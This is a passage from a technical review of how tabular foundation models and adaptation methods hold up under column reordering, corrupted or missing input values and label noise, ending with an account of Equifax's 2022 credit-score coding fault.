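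The sizes of the gaps also suggest that they are differences between averages. TabPFN's largest gap is 8.02 points, on cylinder-bands, where 108 of the 540 rows serve as queries. Two single trials could differ by eight rows (7.41 points) or nine (8.33), but not by 8.02 points. Averages over three trials would fit, since 26 rows out of 324 is 8.02%. The other largest gaps also fit averages over three trials. If each average covers the three column orders of one seed, most of the gap reflects the choice of patients, not the order of the columns.

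A second measure, the share of rows whose predicted class stays the same when the columns are reordered, avoids this problem. For TabPFN and the second version of TabICL, this share is 98.2% on average. TabPFN's agreement falls to 90.4% on cylinder-bands. The lowest figure is 78.0%, on a dataset with six classes where TabPFN's accuracy is 0.216. Column order seems to matter most where the model's predictions are already uncertain. These results show that Hu and Ghelichi's description of TabPFN as unaffected by column order is only approximately true.

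Users can reduce the remaining effect by averaging predictions over several column orders, as the released models do. If the order shifts a predicted probability at random, averaging over 32 independent orders divides the typical shift by √32, or about 5.7, but takes 32 forward passes. Averaging does not help when a query's columns no longer match the context.

### Why the models mark positions at all

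TabPFN processes columns in pairs and adds a position signal to each pair. TabICL uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each column's vector by an angle that depends on the column's position. The second version of TabICL also combines each column with others at fixed distances from it, wrapping around from the last column to the first.

A model that ignores column position risks confusing rows that have different labels. The standard example is balance-scale, a dataset that records a weight and a distance on each side of a scale, with the direction the scale tips as the label. All four columns contain the same five values equally often, so a model without position information cannot tell them apart. It must treat a row and its mirror image alike, even though their labels are opposite whenever the scale tips. Without its position signal, the first version of TabICL drops from an accuracy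 of 0.987 to 0.493 on this dataset.

The column groups in the second version of TabICL and the column pairs in TabPFN still distinguish one column from another without the position signal, so removing that signal barely hurts performance. But removing it doesn't make the models fully invariant to column order, because a random reordering changes which columns share a group. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* describes the two edits in its discussion as bringing exact column invariance, but its tests support only the narrower kinds of invariance in the table.

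Training a model without the signal from the start reduces accuracy much less than removing the signal afterwards. Retraining the first version of TabICL this way lowered its average accuracy on the study's benchmark only from 0.829 to 0.821.

Mitra, a third foundation model, has no position signal and treats every column identically. At least 99.5% of its predicted classes stay the same after reordering. Its average accuracy is 0.860, and it scores about 0.96 on balance-scale. Mitra can probably tell the columns apart by how their values relate to the labels, because each row has a separate label cell that the model can use from the first layer.

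Mitra's insensitivity to column order does not protect it when only the query is reordered, because its attention compares each query value with the context values in the same column. If a patient's body weight is in the creatinine column, Mitra compares it with the other patients' creatinine values, as TabPFN would.

Some models read column names. TabuLa-8B, a language model adapted to tables, receives each row as text that pairs every value with its column name. Moving "creatinine: 2.3" to the front of a query therefore doesn't change the query's meaning, even if the context rows use another order. The prediction might still change a little, because a language model reads its input as a sequence.

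The Datum-wise Transformer, a network built to detect artificially generated tables, also removes the dependence on column order. It encodes each pair of column name and value separately and attaches no position to the pairs, so it treats a row as an unordered set.

Both designs rely on column names matching the values beneath them. If a faulty export shifts the values but not the header, the text will read "creatinine: 60" for a patient who weighs 60 kilograms. The input is then wrong rather than just reordered, and the model can detect the error only by recognising that the value is implausible.

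### Errors in TabPFN's context and query

Papastergios and Gounaris (2025), in *Out in the Wild*, studied ordinary data errors in more than 10,000 experiments with TabPFN on 67 datasets. They compared results with a clean context and query, a clean context and corrupted query, and errors in both. They left out a corrupted context with a clean query because a practitioner would be unlikely to clean every new row but not the stable context.

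Each test introduced one of three kinds of error: missing values, numbers multiplied by 10, 100 or 1,000, or categories swapped with others from the same column. The errors affected 10%, 20% or 40% of rows but only about a fifth of the columns, so even the highest level changed only roughly 8% of all cells.

The experiments evaluate the embeddings from TabPFN's last layer, not its predictions. They measure how far a row's embedding is from the one it would have if all the data were clean, and how well a linear classifier trained on the embeddings recovers the correct labels.

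The embeddings of corrupted query rows moved far from their clean positions even at the lowest level of corruption, and a clean context reduced this shift only slightly. Errors in the context also moved the embeddings of clean query rows, and moved them further as the errors became more common. In this case, the reverse of a faulty data feed, a correct record for today's patient gets a different embedding because the records of past patients are wrong.

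The three errors had different effects:

- Missing values did the least damage in most settings, which fits their presence in pretraining.
- Swapped categories did the most, and gained the most from a clean context.
- Rescaled numbers gained the least from a clean context, but a linear classifier could separate the affected rows from clean ones almost perfectly.

That last result suggests a way to catch unit errors, because it shows that the embeddings contain information about the error. However, the classifier learned from rows already labeled as clean or corrupted, so the result doesn't show that a hospital could detect an error it has never seen.

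Distance between embeddings is a doubtful measure of harm. In the earlier example with one noisy feature, training on matching noise halved both the weight on that feature and the error on noisy rows. Similarly, a model that learns from a faulty context to rely less on a column should produce different embeddings, but it could also predict better on faulty queries.

The linear classifier has a different weakness, because Papastergios and Gounaris train it on embeddings of the query rows. It can adapt to errors in those rows in a way that a deployed model cannot. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, a linear classifier fitted to TabPFN's final representations had an accuracy of only 0.582 across 42 datasets, far below the model's own. The information such a classifier can recover is therefore a poor guide to TabPFN's predictions.

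Papastergios and Gounaris also find that fewer than 5,000 clean context rows give results about as good as 5,000 to 10,000. They appear to have compared smaller datasets with larger ones, so the result may not mean that users can save money by cleaning fewer rows of a given dataset. A fairer test would vary the number of context rows within one dataset.

### Corrupted queries in microbiome data

Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, come closer to testing a clean-trained model on corrupted inputs. They corrupt only the query, not the context, and score the actual predictions. Their six datasets describe the gut bacteria of patients with cirrhosis, inflammatory bowel disease, obesity or type 2 diabetes, and of people without the disease. Each dataset has between 54 and 344 samples and several hundred columns.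 Each column gives the share of one species, or taxon, in each sample, and most entries are zero.

They test four foundation models: TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT and ContextTab, which also reads column names. They compare these with a random forest and XGBoost. For each dataset, they leave a set of taxa they consider informative unchanged and alter the rest in three ways.

| Change to the query | Situation it imitates | Largest reported loss in AUROC | Largest reported gain |
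|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the most abundant taxa | a laboratory does not detect some taxa | 13 points (TabDPT, bowel disease) | 11.6 points (XGBoost, diabetes) |
| Turn small values into zeros | less sensitive sequencing | 12.1 points (ContextTab, obesity) | 19.7 points (TabDPT, diabetes) |
| Fill zeros with non-zero values | more sensitive sequencing | 32.1 points (TabDPT, cirrhosis) | none |

Filling the zeros did by far the most harm. TabDPT lost over 31 points on both cirrhosis datasets, leaving it near chance. TabICL and ContextTab also had many significant losses, while TabPFN, XGBoost and the random forest had fewer. All six models got significantly worse on one of the diabetes datasets.

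Filled zeros can mislead a model that looks for similar rows. Suppose one taxon is informative, and 100 others are present (1) or absent (0). The query has the informative taxon and none of the others. Context patient P has the informative taxon and five others. Patient Q lacks the informative taxon and has eight others.

| Squared distance from the query | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean query | 5 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
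| Query with all 100 zeros filled | 95 | 1 + 92 = 93 |

Filling the zeros moves the query closer to Q, although the value in its informative column is unchanged. Patients with more taxa of any kind now look more similar to the query, whatever their diagnosis. A model that had learned to ignore the other 100 columns would not be affected.

Perciballi and colleagues conclude that protecting the informative taxa is not enough to keep predictions stable. The study's design weakens this conclusion, partly because the protected values still change. The shares in a sample must add up to one, so the procedure rescales every row after filling it. If the protected taxa make up 10% of a sample and the filled values double its total, their share falls to 5%.

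The other is how they choose which taxa to protect. They rank the taxa by how strongly each differs between the classes, remove them from the top until a random forest's AUROC would fall by more than three points, and protect the ones removed. The random forest can predict almost as well without the protected taxa, so the unprotected ones still carry most of the information. In the obesity dataset, the method protects one taxon out of 465. Any model would probably suffer some of these losses when useful features become wrong.

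The cause of TabDPT's collapse is also uncertain. Perciballi and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data contained many zeros, so a query without them no longer matches any context row. But TabDPT accepts at most 100 features, so each of these tables must first be reduced by principal component analysis. This replaces the taxa with weighted sums of many taxa, and replacing hundreds of zeros with other values could change every sum at once.

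TabDPT's large gain when zeros were added looks less impressive because its clean AUROC on that diabetes dataset was 0.572, barely better than chance, and the dataset has only 96 samples.

The highest severity fills nearly all the zeros, which is probably a more extreme change than switching laboratories would cause. Perciballi and colleagues also acknowledge that a taxon missed by one laboratory would usually have a value just above the detection limit, whereas they draw replacements from all of that taxon's non-zero values. For the removal test, it is unclear what the models receive in place of a removed column, and TabFSBench showed that the choice of fill value can change which model does best.

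Even so, all the models were tested on the same corrupted rows, and the tree-based models lost much less performance than three of the four foundation models when zeros were filled in. A hospital whose new samples come from a different sequencing machine therefore has good reason to include a random forest in its comparison.

### A stress test on 62 samples

*GOTabPFN* provides weaker evidence because its test uses a dataset of 62 samples. Accuracy collapsed after a permutation but fell only slightly under strong noise. Each sample accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so the loss under noise amounts to two additional mistakes, which could easily be chance.

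The permutation moved whole rows and kept the columns in order, so the collapse is not evidence that the model is sensitive to column order.

The noise result may also be weak evidence about TabPFN itself. GOTabPFN first places related columns next to each other, then compresses each group of adjacent columns into a single number and passes only those numbers to TabPFN. If 25 columns in a group carry the same signal, averaging them reduces independent noise to a fifth of its original size, so the compression could account for the robustness. The compression would also make the system vulnerable to a query with its columns in a different order, because each group would then combine the wrong features.

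### Irrelevant columns and wrong labels

Hu and Ghelichi reach a much more favourable conclusion about TabPFN. They generate two-class datasets in which only two features matter, then degrade them in controlled ways. With 1,500 context rows and six irrelevant features, TabPFN's AUROC is 0.974. It stays high when irrelevant columns bring the total to 512 features, and when up to 128 of the columns are distorted copies of the useful ones. In another test, with 6,000 rows, AUROC does not fall when 35% of the labels are wrong.

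In the test with random columns, TabPFN's attention stayed on the two useful features, which ranked first and second throughout, even with 510 useless columns. This is impressive because in ordinary linear regression with 1,500 rows and 512 independent, normally distributed features, estimating so many weights would raise the expected squared error by about half of the noise variance.

The wrong labels must have been only in the context. If 35% of the test labels had also been flipped, even a perfect model would have scored an AUROC of only about 0.65 on two equally common classes.

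A vote among many rows can be right despite such errors. If 25 neighbours with equal weights all belong to the correct class and each label has a 35% chance of being wrong, the majority is still right 94% of the time, compared with 65% for a single neighbour. TabPFN's attention weights are often far from equal, and on real datasets the largest averages 0.925. The model presumably spreads its attention more widely when similar rows have conflicting labels, or combines labels in other layers.

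A vote tolerates random errors more easily than any other kind. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* flipped the labels of the 15% of context rows that lie closest to all the others. Across 24 datasets, this lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and TabICL's by 3.3. Fewer labels were wrong than in the artificial data, but the errors were concentrated in the rows that influence the most queries.

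These results do not conflict with those from the microbiome data, because the faults are different. An irrelevant column appears in both the context and the query, so the model can learn from the context that the column is unrelated to the label. A wrong label in the context leaves the query's features intact. Neither fault puts a false value in a query column that was useful for prediction in the context, but a laboratory can do so by changing its units or attaching a result to the wrong patient. A clean context makes this kind of error worse in one respect, because the model learns from it to rely on the column.

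The datasets also differ. A model can easily find two strong features with 1,500 rows, but a few hundred gut samples give it little basis for deciding which of several hundred taxa to ignore. The two studies partly agree about TabPFN, which was also among the models less affected when zeros were filled in the microbiome benchmark.

In the test with correlated columns, TabPFN divided its attention between the useful features and their distorted copies. This might reduce the effect of a fault in one of them, as splitting the weight between two identical columns did in the linear example. Testing this would require corrupting one of the useful columns in the query while leaving its copies intact. For future work, Hu and Ghelichi list a related experiment in which the model predicts on a stressed version of a base dataset.

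## Preparing a model for corruption that cannot be foreseen

A hospital cannot list every fault that might appear in its model's input data, so researchers have looked for ways to prepare a model without specifying the faults in advance. Each method still makes some assumption, such as that only a few features will be missing or that the model will receive many patients' records at once. QuAIL needs a quality score for every column in advance.

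The methods also differ in how strictly they keep to training on clean data. Some hide values in the training rows, so missing values are no longer unforeseen. Others train on clean rows but change the model or its predictions at deployment, whereas the usual protocol tests a frozen model.

### Planning for the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, design classifiers for cases where features vanish after training, for example because a sensor fails. They treat the problem as a game in which the classifier's weights are chosen first and an opponent then deletes the features whose absence does the most harm. The common remedy is to penalise large weights, which spreads weight more evenly across the features, but Globerson and Roweis argue that this penalty is too generic to protect a classifier on its particular task.

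For a linear classifier with labels of 1 and −1, this minimax objective can take the form

minimise λ Σ w_j² + Σ_i max_D [1 − y_i (b + Σ_{j not in D} w_j x_ij)]₊

where b is a constant and D is a set of K deleted features, chosen separately for each row i. The bracket [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a row adds no loss if it stays on the correct side of the threshold by a margin of at least 1 after the worst deletion. Quadratic programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the weights.

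Globerson and Roweis tested the idea on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and filtering spam. Suppose every spam message contains "prize" twice and "winner" and "urgent" once each, while legitimate training messages contain none of these words. A filter adds up the weights of the words and flags a message if the total exceeds 1. The minimax filter in the table allows for one deletion, with λ close to zero.

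| Filter | Weight of "prize" | Weight of "winner" | Weight of "urgent" | Total for a spam message | Lowest total with one word removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary penalty on large weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Minimax | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

All three filters catch the complete message, but the first two miss it if the spammer leaves out "prize". The ordinary penalty spreads the weight, yet "prize" still contributes two-thirds of the total because it appears twice. The minimax filter gives "prize" half the weight of the other words, so each word contributes 1.

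This protection can make the filter flag legitimate messages. A legitimate message that contains "winner" and "urgent" once each scores 2 on the minimax filter, which flags it, but only 0.67 on the ordinary one. The larger weights also make the minimax filter more sensitive to wrong values, so an error in the count of "urgent" changes its total three times as much as the ordinary filter's.

The developers must choose K in advance. If they set it too low, the model may fail when more than K features disappear. If they set it too high, the model performs worse on clean data in order to guard against deletions that may never happen. The opponent can also delete a different feature from each row, which is harsher than a broken feed that removes the same column from every row.

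### Hiding values during training

A simpler approach hides a random share of a row's values each time the row comes up in training. The model must predict from the remaining values, so it learns to use features that carry overlapping information.

Suppose the label is three times the first of two features. The second feature has no effect of its own, but its correlation with the first is 0.8. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Training hides each value with probability 0.2. The table gives the mean squared error of the best linear predictions under three kinds of training.

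| Training | Clean row | First feature missing | First feature from another patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows only, later gaps filled with the mean | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Masked rows, gaps filled with the mean | 0.25 | 5.76 | 11.91 |
| Masked rows, gaps marked as missing | 0 | 3.24 | 18 |

If missing values are filled with the mean, the model has to use the same two weights for complete and incomplete rows. Masking lowers the first weight from 3 to 2.48 and raises the second from 0 to 0.81. This reduces the damage from both faults but makes predictions on clean rows slightly worse.

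With a marker for missing values, the model can use different weights for complete and incomplete rows. It keeps weights of 3 and 0 for complete rows. When the first feature is missing, it predicts 2.4 times the second, which is the best linear prediction in that case. But a value from another patient has no marker, so the model treats that row as complete and makes the same error as a model trained without masked rows.

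Masking helps here only because the features overlap. In the earlier model with independent features and weights of 3, 2 and 1, masking does not change the best weights.

### MIRRAMS and changing patterns of gaps

*MIRRAMS* builds on masking to prepare a neural network for a different pattern of missing values at deployment, such as when a hospital changes how it records patient data. The method assumes that the complete data would have the same distribution during training and at deployment, and that only the pattern of missing values changes. The developers do not see any test rows in advance.

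Let A be a training row with whatever gaps it already has, and let B be the same row after random masking has hidden further values. B stands in for the unknown test rows. The method uses mutual information, I(U; V), which measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V. If Y is the label and f the network's prediction, the conditions are

I(f(A); Y) ≈ I(A; Y),

I(f(B); Y) ≈ I(B; Y),

I(f(A); f(B)) ≈ I(f(A); Y) ≈ I(f(B); Y).

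The first two conditions ensure that the predictions keep all the information about the label that the rows contain. The last ensures that a patient's two predictions share only that information, so they should not reflect irrelevant details of her record.

Nobody can usually calculate these quantities directly, so the method replaces them with three losses:

- L₁ is the usual prediction error on A, −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
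- L₂ is the same error on B.
- L₃ is the error on B when the class predicted for A takes the place of the correct label. It counts only rows where the network gives that class a probability of at least 0.95.

The network minimises L₁ + 15L₂ + 15L₃, averaged over the training rows. The masking rate is 0.2 throughout.

The link between L₁ and the first condition is exact in theory. The remaining uncertainty about the label after seeing the prediction is

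H(Y | f(A)) = H(Y | A) + E[KL(P(Y | A) ‖ P(Y | f(A)))],

where KL measures the difference between two distributions. The network cannot change the first term on the right. The second equals I(A; Y) − I(f(A); Y), the information lost between the row and the prediction, so reducing the total reduces that loss. The same argument connects L₂ to the second condition.

The argument for L₃ is weaker because it assumes that the trained network is almost certain about every unmasked row. That may hold for clear photographs, but a well-calibrated network would give a patient with a 20% risk of return a probability of 80% for the more likely outcome, so it would never include her in L₃.

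The derivation also assumes that A and B are about equally informative about the label. If one feature carries all the information, hiding it a fifth of the time removes a fifth of the information. With two identical copies of that feature, the loss is only 4%, because both are hidden in one row in 25.

*MIRRAMS* notes that random masking can produce any pattern of gaps, but some patterns are so rare that this gives little practical protection. Training would hide ten particular laboratory columns together in about one row in ten million. Random gaps are also unrelated to the patient's condition, so they do not teach a network to link kidney failure with blanks from the earlier laboratory machine that could not record high creatinine values. The claim that the method needs no assumption about why values are missing therefore seems too strong.

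The experiments use ten two-class datasets and average the results over three runs. The table gives the AUROC in percent when most of the gaps depend on other recorded features. The first three columns of scores are for models trained on a complete table, and the last is for models trained on a table with 15% of its values missing.

| Model | Complete test rows | 15% missing | 30% missing | 30% missing, trained with 15% missing |
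|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRRAMS | 91.88 | 89.26 | 87.58 | 87.50 |
| XGBoost | 91.17 | 82.33 | 75.33 | 86.29 |
| CatBoost | 89.84 | 87.19 | 83.96 | 84.32 |
| SAINT | 90.03 | 85.44 | 82.35 | 85.89 |
| Random forest | 88.19 | 83.96 | 81.59 | 82.94 |
| TabTransformer | 86.83 | 83.35 | 81.66 | 80.95 |

After training on a complete table, MIRRAMS leads XGBoost by about 12 points when 30% of the test values are missing. But MIRRAMS masks values during training even when the table is complete, while XGBoost trains on the table as it is. When XGBoost is trained on data with 15% of values missing, the lead shrinks to 1.2 points, and XGBoost's score on complete rows drops by only 0.9 points. A developer could probably get most of MIRRAMS's benefit by masking some of the values in XGBoost's training data.

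The scores are almost the same when gaps also depend on the missing values themselves. But in that test the chance of a gap depends on a randomly weighted sum of all the features, so in a table with 20 columns the missing value is only one influence among 20. A machine that always blanks out high readings would be a much harder case. None of the experiments put a wrong value in a cell, and MIRRAMS marks each gap with an embedding, like the model in the last row of the masking example. Such a network would probably not cope well with a wrong value, such as another patient's creatinine.

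### Adjusting predictions to a batch

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled rows from deployment to change a trained model or its outputs. TENT, a well-known method from image recognition, adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more certain. TENT has no labels to check the predictions against, so it can also make wrong ones more certain.

*AdapTable* changes only the trained model's outputs, so it also works with decision trees. It needs a batch of 64 rows, the average of each training column and the share of each class in the training data. It has two parts, a calibrator and a label-distribution handler.

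The calibrator is a small neural network that estimates how much to trust each prediction. For every value in the batch, it receives the difference from the column's training average. It combines these differences across columns and uses them, along with the model's original scores, to produce a "temperature" for each row. Dividing a row's scores by a temperature above 1 brings its class probabilities closer together.

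The method then ranks the rows by the gap in predicted probability between their two most likely classes. It softens the least certain quarter of the predictions, sharpens the most certain quarter and leaves the rest alone. The temperature is 1.5ρ/(ρ − 1), where ρ is the ratio of the largest class to the smallest in training. With classes of 90% and 10%, the temperature is 1.69, but with 52% and 48% it is 19.5, which moves the least certain predictions close to 50/50.

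The calibrator trains on the same clean rows as the model. Column averages in its training batches differ from the overall training averages only by chance, so it is not trained on large shifts. On HELOC, a credit dataset, its temperatures still rise with the size of the shift.

The label-distribution handler estimates how common each class is among the new rows and multiplies each class probability by

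estimated new share / training share.

The method multiplies each outcome's calibrated probability by the ratio of its estimated rate in the new data to its rate in the past data, rescales the results to add up to 1, and averages them with the calibrated probabilities. Suppose 10% of past patients returned, an estimated 30% of new patients will return, and the model gives one patient a calibrated 40% chance of returning. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for return and 0.6 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.467 for no return, which rescale to 72% and 28%. Averaging 72% with the original 40% gives 56%, so the prediction changes from no return to return.

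This correction follows from Bayes' rule if returning patients look the same as before and have only become more common. That condition fails when a column is corrupted, because the same patients now have different records. Suppose a unit error makes the model give every patient a 60% chance of return. Without the temperature step, the handler estimates from the first batch that 89% of patients will return, and it makes the fault worse by raising each prediction to 80%.

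The estimate is also biased when nothing has changed. To estimate the new shares, the handler first divides each prediction by the training shares, which turns a 10% chance of return into 50%. If the model's predictions barely differ between patients and most are near 10%, the handler's estimate is that about half will return. The cut-off for predicting a return then falls from 50% to about 25%.

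A lower cut-off tends to raise balanced accuracy and macro F1 when one class is rare, even without any shift. This may explain part of AdapTable's gain on the childhood lead data, where it raises balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 69.2%. The unadapted network appeared to put every child in the larger class. One could measure how much of the gain comes from adaptation by comparing AdapTable with the original network at a lower cut-off chosen on validation rows.

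AdapTable's gains vary widely across the six datasets with real shifts. On HELOC, where the model trains on applicants with an external risk estimate above 63 and predicts for the rest, AdapTable raises macro F1 from 38.2% to 64.5%. On hospital readmission, it raises macro F1 only from 60.2% to 61.7%.

### Updating the model in use

*Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adapts a model without an extra training stage or access to the training rows, but it still requires the original class shares. The method processes batches of 512 rows in three steps.

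1. It estimates the new class shares from confident predictions only, which with two classes means those of at least 70%. It corrects this estimate for expected errors, smooths it across batches and rescales the predictions to match.
2. It updates the network to make its predictions more certain. It uses only rows whose predictions are close to the average for similar rows in the batch, and gives more weight to those with a clear winner.
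3. It runs three copies of the network that learn at different speeds and combines their predictions, because the best speed varies between datasets.

Comparing a row with similar rows could keep a scattered error from influencing the update. This protects less well against a unit change, because the neighbouring rows all contain the same error and may be consistent with each other.

The method's results on six datasets with real shifts depend heavily on the measure. The table gives percentages for a multi-layer perceptron.

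| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 54.4 | 64.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 |
| Voting | 79.1 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| Health insurance | 65.8 | 72.4 | 70.7 | 65.3 |
| ASSIST | 55.9 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 63.8 |
| Diabetes | 60.8 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| Hypertension | 58.8 | 62.2 | 61.7 | 56.4 |

Average accuracy rises by 4.3 points and average F1 by 11.4, but average balanced accuracy rises by only 0.4. On hypertension, F1 rises from 55.5% to 73.8% while balanced accuracy falls by more than five points.

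The published scores can be used to work out how adaptation changed the network's predictions. About 58% of the people in the test set have hypertension. Before adaptation, the network correctly classified roughly 44% of them and 79% of the people without it. Afterwards, it correctly classified 91% of those with hypertension but only 22% of those without. Predicting hypertension for everybody would also give an F1 of about 74%, so the higher F1 after adaptation is not evidence of a better model.

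TENT fails in the opposite direction on the same data. Its accuracy falls to 41.7% and its F1 to 0.5%, so it must be predicting that almost nobody has hypertension. A hospital without labels for its new patients could not directly detect either change.

### From batches to single rows

Adapting a model to a batch makes each patient's prediction depend on the other patients in the batch, and it requires waiting until enough patients have arrived. Small batches give poor estimates of the class shares. If 10% of patients return, the share in a random batch of 512 typically differs from that by 1.3 percentage points, and in a batch of 64 by 3.8 points, even with perfect labels.

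Adapting a model to a single row is much harder than adapting it to a batch. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022), a study of image models, explains that one input is not enough to estimate the statistics for the normalisation layers, and that updates based on it are very noisy. Its workaround is to store recent inputs and update the model once enough new ones have been stored. If a hospital used this method, the first patients after a laboratory change would get predictions from a model that had adapted to older, correct records.

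*SITA* (2021) reports that average accuracy on ImageNet-C falls from 20.5% to 0.3% when the adaptation method TENT adapts to one image at a time. AugBN, which uses altered copies of the image, reaches 25.0%. Altered copies are less useful for tables than for photographs, because even a small change to a row may make it describe a different patient. When Zhou and colleagues tried an adaptation method that relies on such copies, accuracy on HELOC fell from 54.4% to 46.4% even at the mildest setting.

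*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) instead uses the geometry of an image classifier's last layer. The decision depends only on differences between the class scores, so a corruption can move an image's internal representation in many directions without changing the decision. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 1,049 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions have no effect on the decision. The method removes movement in those directions and measures what remains relative to a new origin.

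This may not help much with tables. When there are two classes, the prediction from a linear last layer depends on only one direction in the layer's input. If a patient's record has moved along that direction, one cannot tell from a single row whether the cause is a fault or a real change in her health.

### Testing on faults outside the design

The table compares what each method needs with the faults in its published tests.

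| Method | Needed in advance | Clean training | Faults tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globerson and Roweis | the number of features that may vanish | clean rows, but the objective includes deletions | deleted features |
| MIRRAMS | gaps that the model can recognise | no, because training masks values | missing values |
| AdapTable | training class shares and column averages | yes, but predictions depend on the batch | real shifts, noise, replaced values, resampled rows |
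| Zhou and colleagues | training class shares | yes, but the model changes in use | real shifts |

Only AdapTable's tests go clearly beyond the problem it was designed for, which is a change in class shares. They apply six "common corruptions" to three datasets. Two add mild noise. In one, the noise is at most a tenth of the column's standard deviation, and in the other, the noise has a standard deviation of that size. Two are the tests for missing cells and missing columns described earlier. Both fill the gaps with random training values, so the column version, "Column Drop", is close to within-column shuffling despite its name. The last two leave the values unchanged and resample the test rows so that unusual values of an important feature become common, which is a change in the patients rather than an error in their records.

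AdapTable's developers chose its settings using one of the resampling tests on another dataset, so this kind of change was partly foreseen. The two replacement tests are the most relevant to faulty records. The table gives macro F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Added fault | Unadapted network | AdapTable | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | none | 38.2 | 64.5 | 26.3 |
| HELOC | cells replaced | 31.4 | 53.0 | 21.6 |
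| HELOC | columns replaced | 32.3 | 52.1 | 19.8 |
| Voting | none | 77.3 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| Voting | cells replaced | 72.5 | 74.9 | 2.4 |
| Voting | columns replaced | 72.8 | 75.5 | 2.7 |
| Childhood lead | none | 47.9 | 60.9 | 13.0 |
| Childhood lead | cells replaced | 47.9 | 58.0 | 10.1 |
| Childhood lead | columns replaced | 47.9 | 55.9 | 8.0 |

AdapTable's gains on HELOC and the childhood lead data are large, but they are even larger without any added fault. The test sets already contained a real shift, and AdapTable mostly corrects for that or for the network's tendency to predict one class. These results therefore do not show that it repairs the damage from replaced values. They also do not show that it makes the damage worse, because the unadapted network's score was already so low that the fault could reduce it only slightly. On HELOC, always predicting the same class scores 30.1%.

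The Voting dataset gives a fairer comparison because the unadapted network works well on it. Replacing cells lowers the unadapted network's score by 4.8 points and AdapTable's by 3.7. Replacing columns lowers them by 4.5 and 3.1 points. On this evidence, AdapTable reduces the loss from a fault it wasn't designed for by 1.1 to 1.4 points on one dataset.

A stronger test would leave out one kind of fault at a time. For example, developers could train and tune a method with missing values and noise, test it on shuffled columns, and then repeat this with each of the other faults left out. They would start from test rows without any shift and compare the same model's losses with and without the method.

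## Faulty features in deployed systems and the checks that catch them

Testing with artificial faults is useful only if they resemble real ones. Regulators and lawyers have documented one real fault in some detail. For about three weeks in 2022, Equifax, a large US credit reporting agency, sent lenders credit scores calculated from wrong inputs.

### The Equifax fault

An Equifax server calculates attributes, such as the age of a person's oldest account, from her credit file. A scoring model, such as one of the widely used FICO models, then takes these attributes as its features and turns them into a credit score.

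On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server, which then calculated date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025). The order attributes the fault to "test code" in the live system. The scoring models worked as before but received wrong inputs.

One affected attribute was whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* reports, citing an anonymous industry source, that the number of inquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account were also affected.

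Suppose that on 1 April 2022 the server used 1 January 2021 as the current date. It would calculate the age of an account opened on 1 March 2012 as 106 months instead of 121. Every other account would also appear 15 months too young. The count of recent inquiries would cover December 2020 instead of March 2022, so it could be too high or too low.

Equifax (2022) stated that the fault did not change the information in credit reports, so people would not have detected it by checking their own reports.

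The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax, gives the most precise dates. Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April. The company's statement gives only 6 April as the date of the fix.

### The size of the damage

The published figures count different things:

| Source | People or scores counted | Number |
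|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | scores based on Equifax data that may have been wrong | about 12% of those issued in the period |
| Equifax | people whose score shifted by 25 points or more | fewer than 300,000 |
| CFPB | people whose score was at least 10 points too low | over 600,000 |
| CFPB | people whose score was at least 25 points too low | 139,000 |
| Orrick | people with any wrong score or attribute sent to a third party | about 4 million |

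The first figure comes from a notice to lenders by Fannie Mae (2022), which buys their mortgages. The last comes from *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a report by the law firm Orrick on a lawsuit under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

Equifax's figure doesn't separate increases from decreases. If it covers the same people as the CFPB's, up to 161,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high, which would have exposed lenders to more risk than they knew. On the same assumption about the four million, about 15% of those affected had scores at least 10 points too low.

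The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes how Equifax identified the people affected. Equifax compared the scores and attributes produced by the faulty code with those simulated after the correction. This is close to a corruption test because it compares results from clean and corrupted inputs for the same people. However, it measures how far the scores moved, not how much worse they became at predicting who would repay.

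Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000 over a fault that lowered the scores of about 51,000 residents. It also agreed to pay New York $725,000. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* puts the number of New York residents affected at 76,000 to 77,000. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* lists a $15 million penalty, which also covers how the company handled consumers' disputes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

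The lawsuit's $100 million settlement received preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, and Equifax continues to deny liability. The final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026) by Gibbs Mura, the plaintiffs' lawyers.

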